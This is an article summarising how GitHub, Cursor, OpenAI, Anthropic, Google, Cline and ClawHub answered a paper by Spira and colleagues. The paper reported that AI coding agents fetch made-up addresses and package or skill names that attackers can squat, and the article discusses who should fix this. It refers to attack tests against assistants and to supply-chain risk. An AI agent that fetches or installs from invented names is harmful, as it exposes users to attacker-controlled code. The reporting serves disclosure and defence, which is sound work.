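GitHub, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all ruled that the reports from Spira and colleagues were out of scope for their reward programmes. The paper prints the replies, which the researchers received between February and May 2026.

The table in the previous section gives GitHub's, Cursor's and Anthropic's reasons. OpenAI excludes problems with what a model writes unless they have a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. Anthropic referred the researchers to a separate address for research on model behaviour, but had not answered by the time they wrote the paper. xAI also sent them to a separate safety address, where it acknowledged the report and said it was processing such reports for evaluation.

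A reward programme needs limits, or it would pay for every false statement a model makes. A company that rejects a report may still fix the problem. Cursor rejected the report on 23 March, but the April version of Cursor CLI searched far more often than the January version. The paper doesn't connect the two events.

Other vendors were more open to changes. Google filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub agreed that wrong names put agents' supply chains at risk, but said that a squatted slug alone wasn't enough for an attack because the marketplace also reviews and scans skills.

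The replies leave a gap in responsibility. GitHub attributes the risk to agents and models, Anthropic points to other companies' applications, and OpenClaw treats the installation as the user's decision. Each describes its own part accurately, but the user who typed a correct project name is least likely to notice the mistake.

The maker of the agent should act first against invented addresses, because it controls the step between the model's answer and the fetch. Cursor CLI improved while using the same model, which shows how much changes to that step can achieve. Companies that make both models and agents can't leave this to another company. GitHub is in a similar position, because it also makes Copilot, one of the assistants in the attack tests. Its reply concerned only GitHub.com, and when the researchers wrote the paper, they planned to inform the Copilot team but had not yet done so.

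Model makers can help by training models to search for an address or reply that they can't supply it. Platforms can reserve the most predictable names, and employers can decide which keys an agent receives. For lapsed.example, the vendor has the first responsibility because it published the address and then let its registration lapse.
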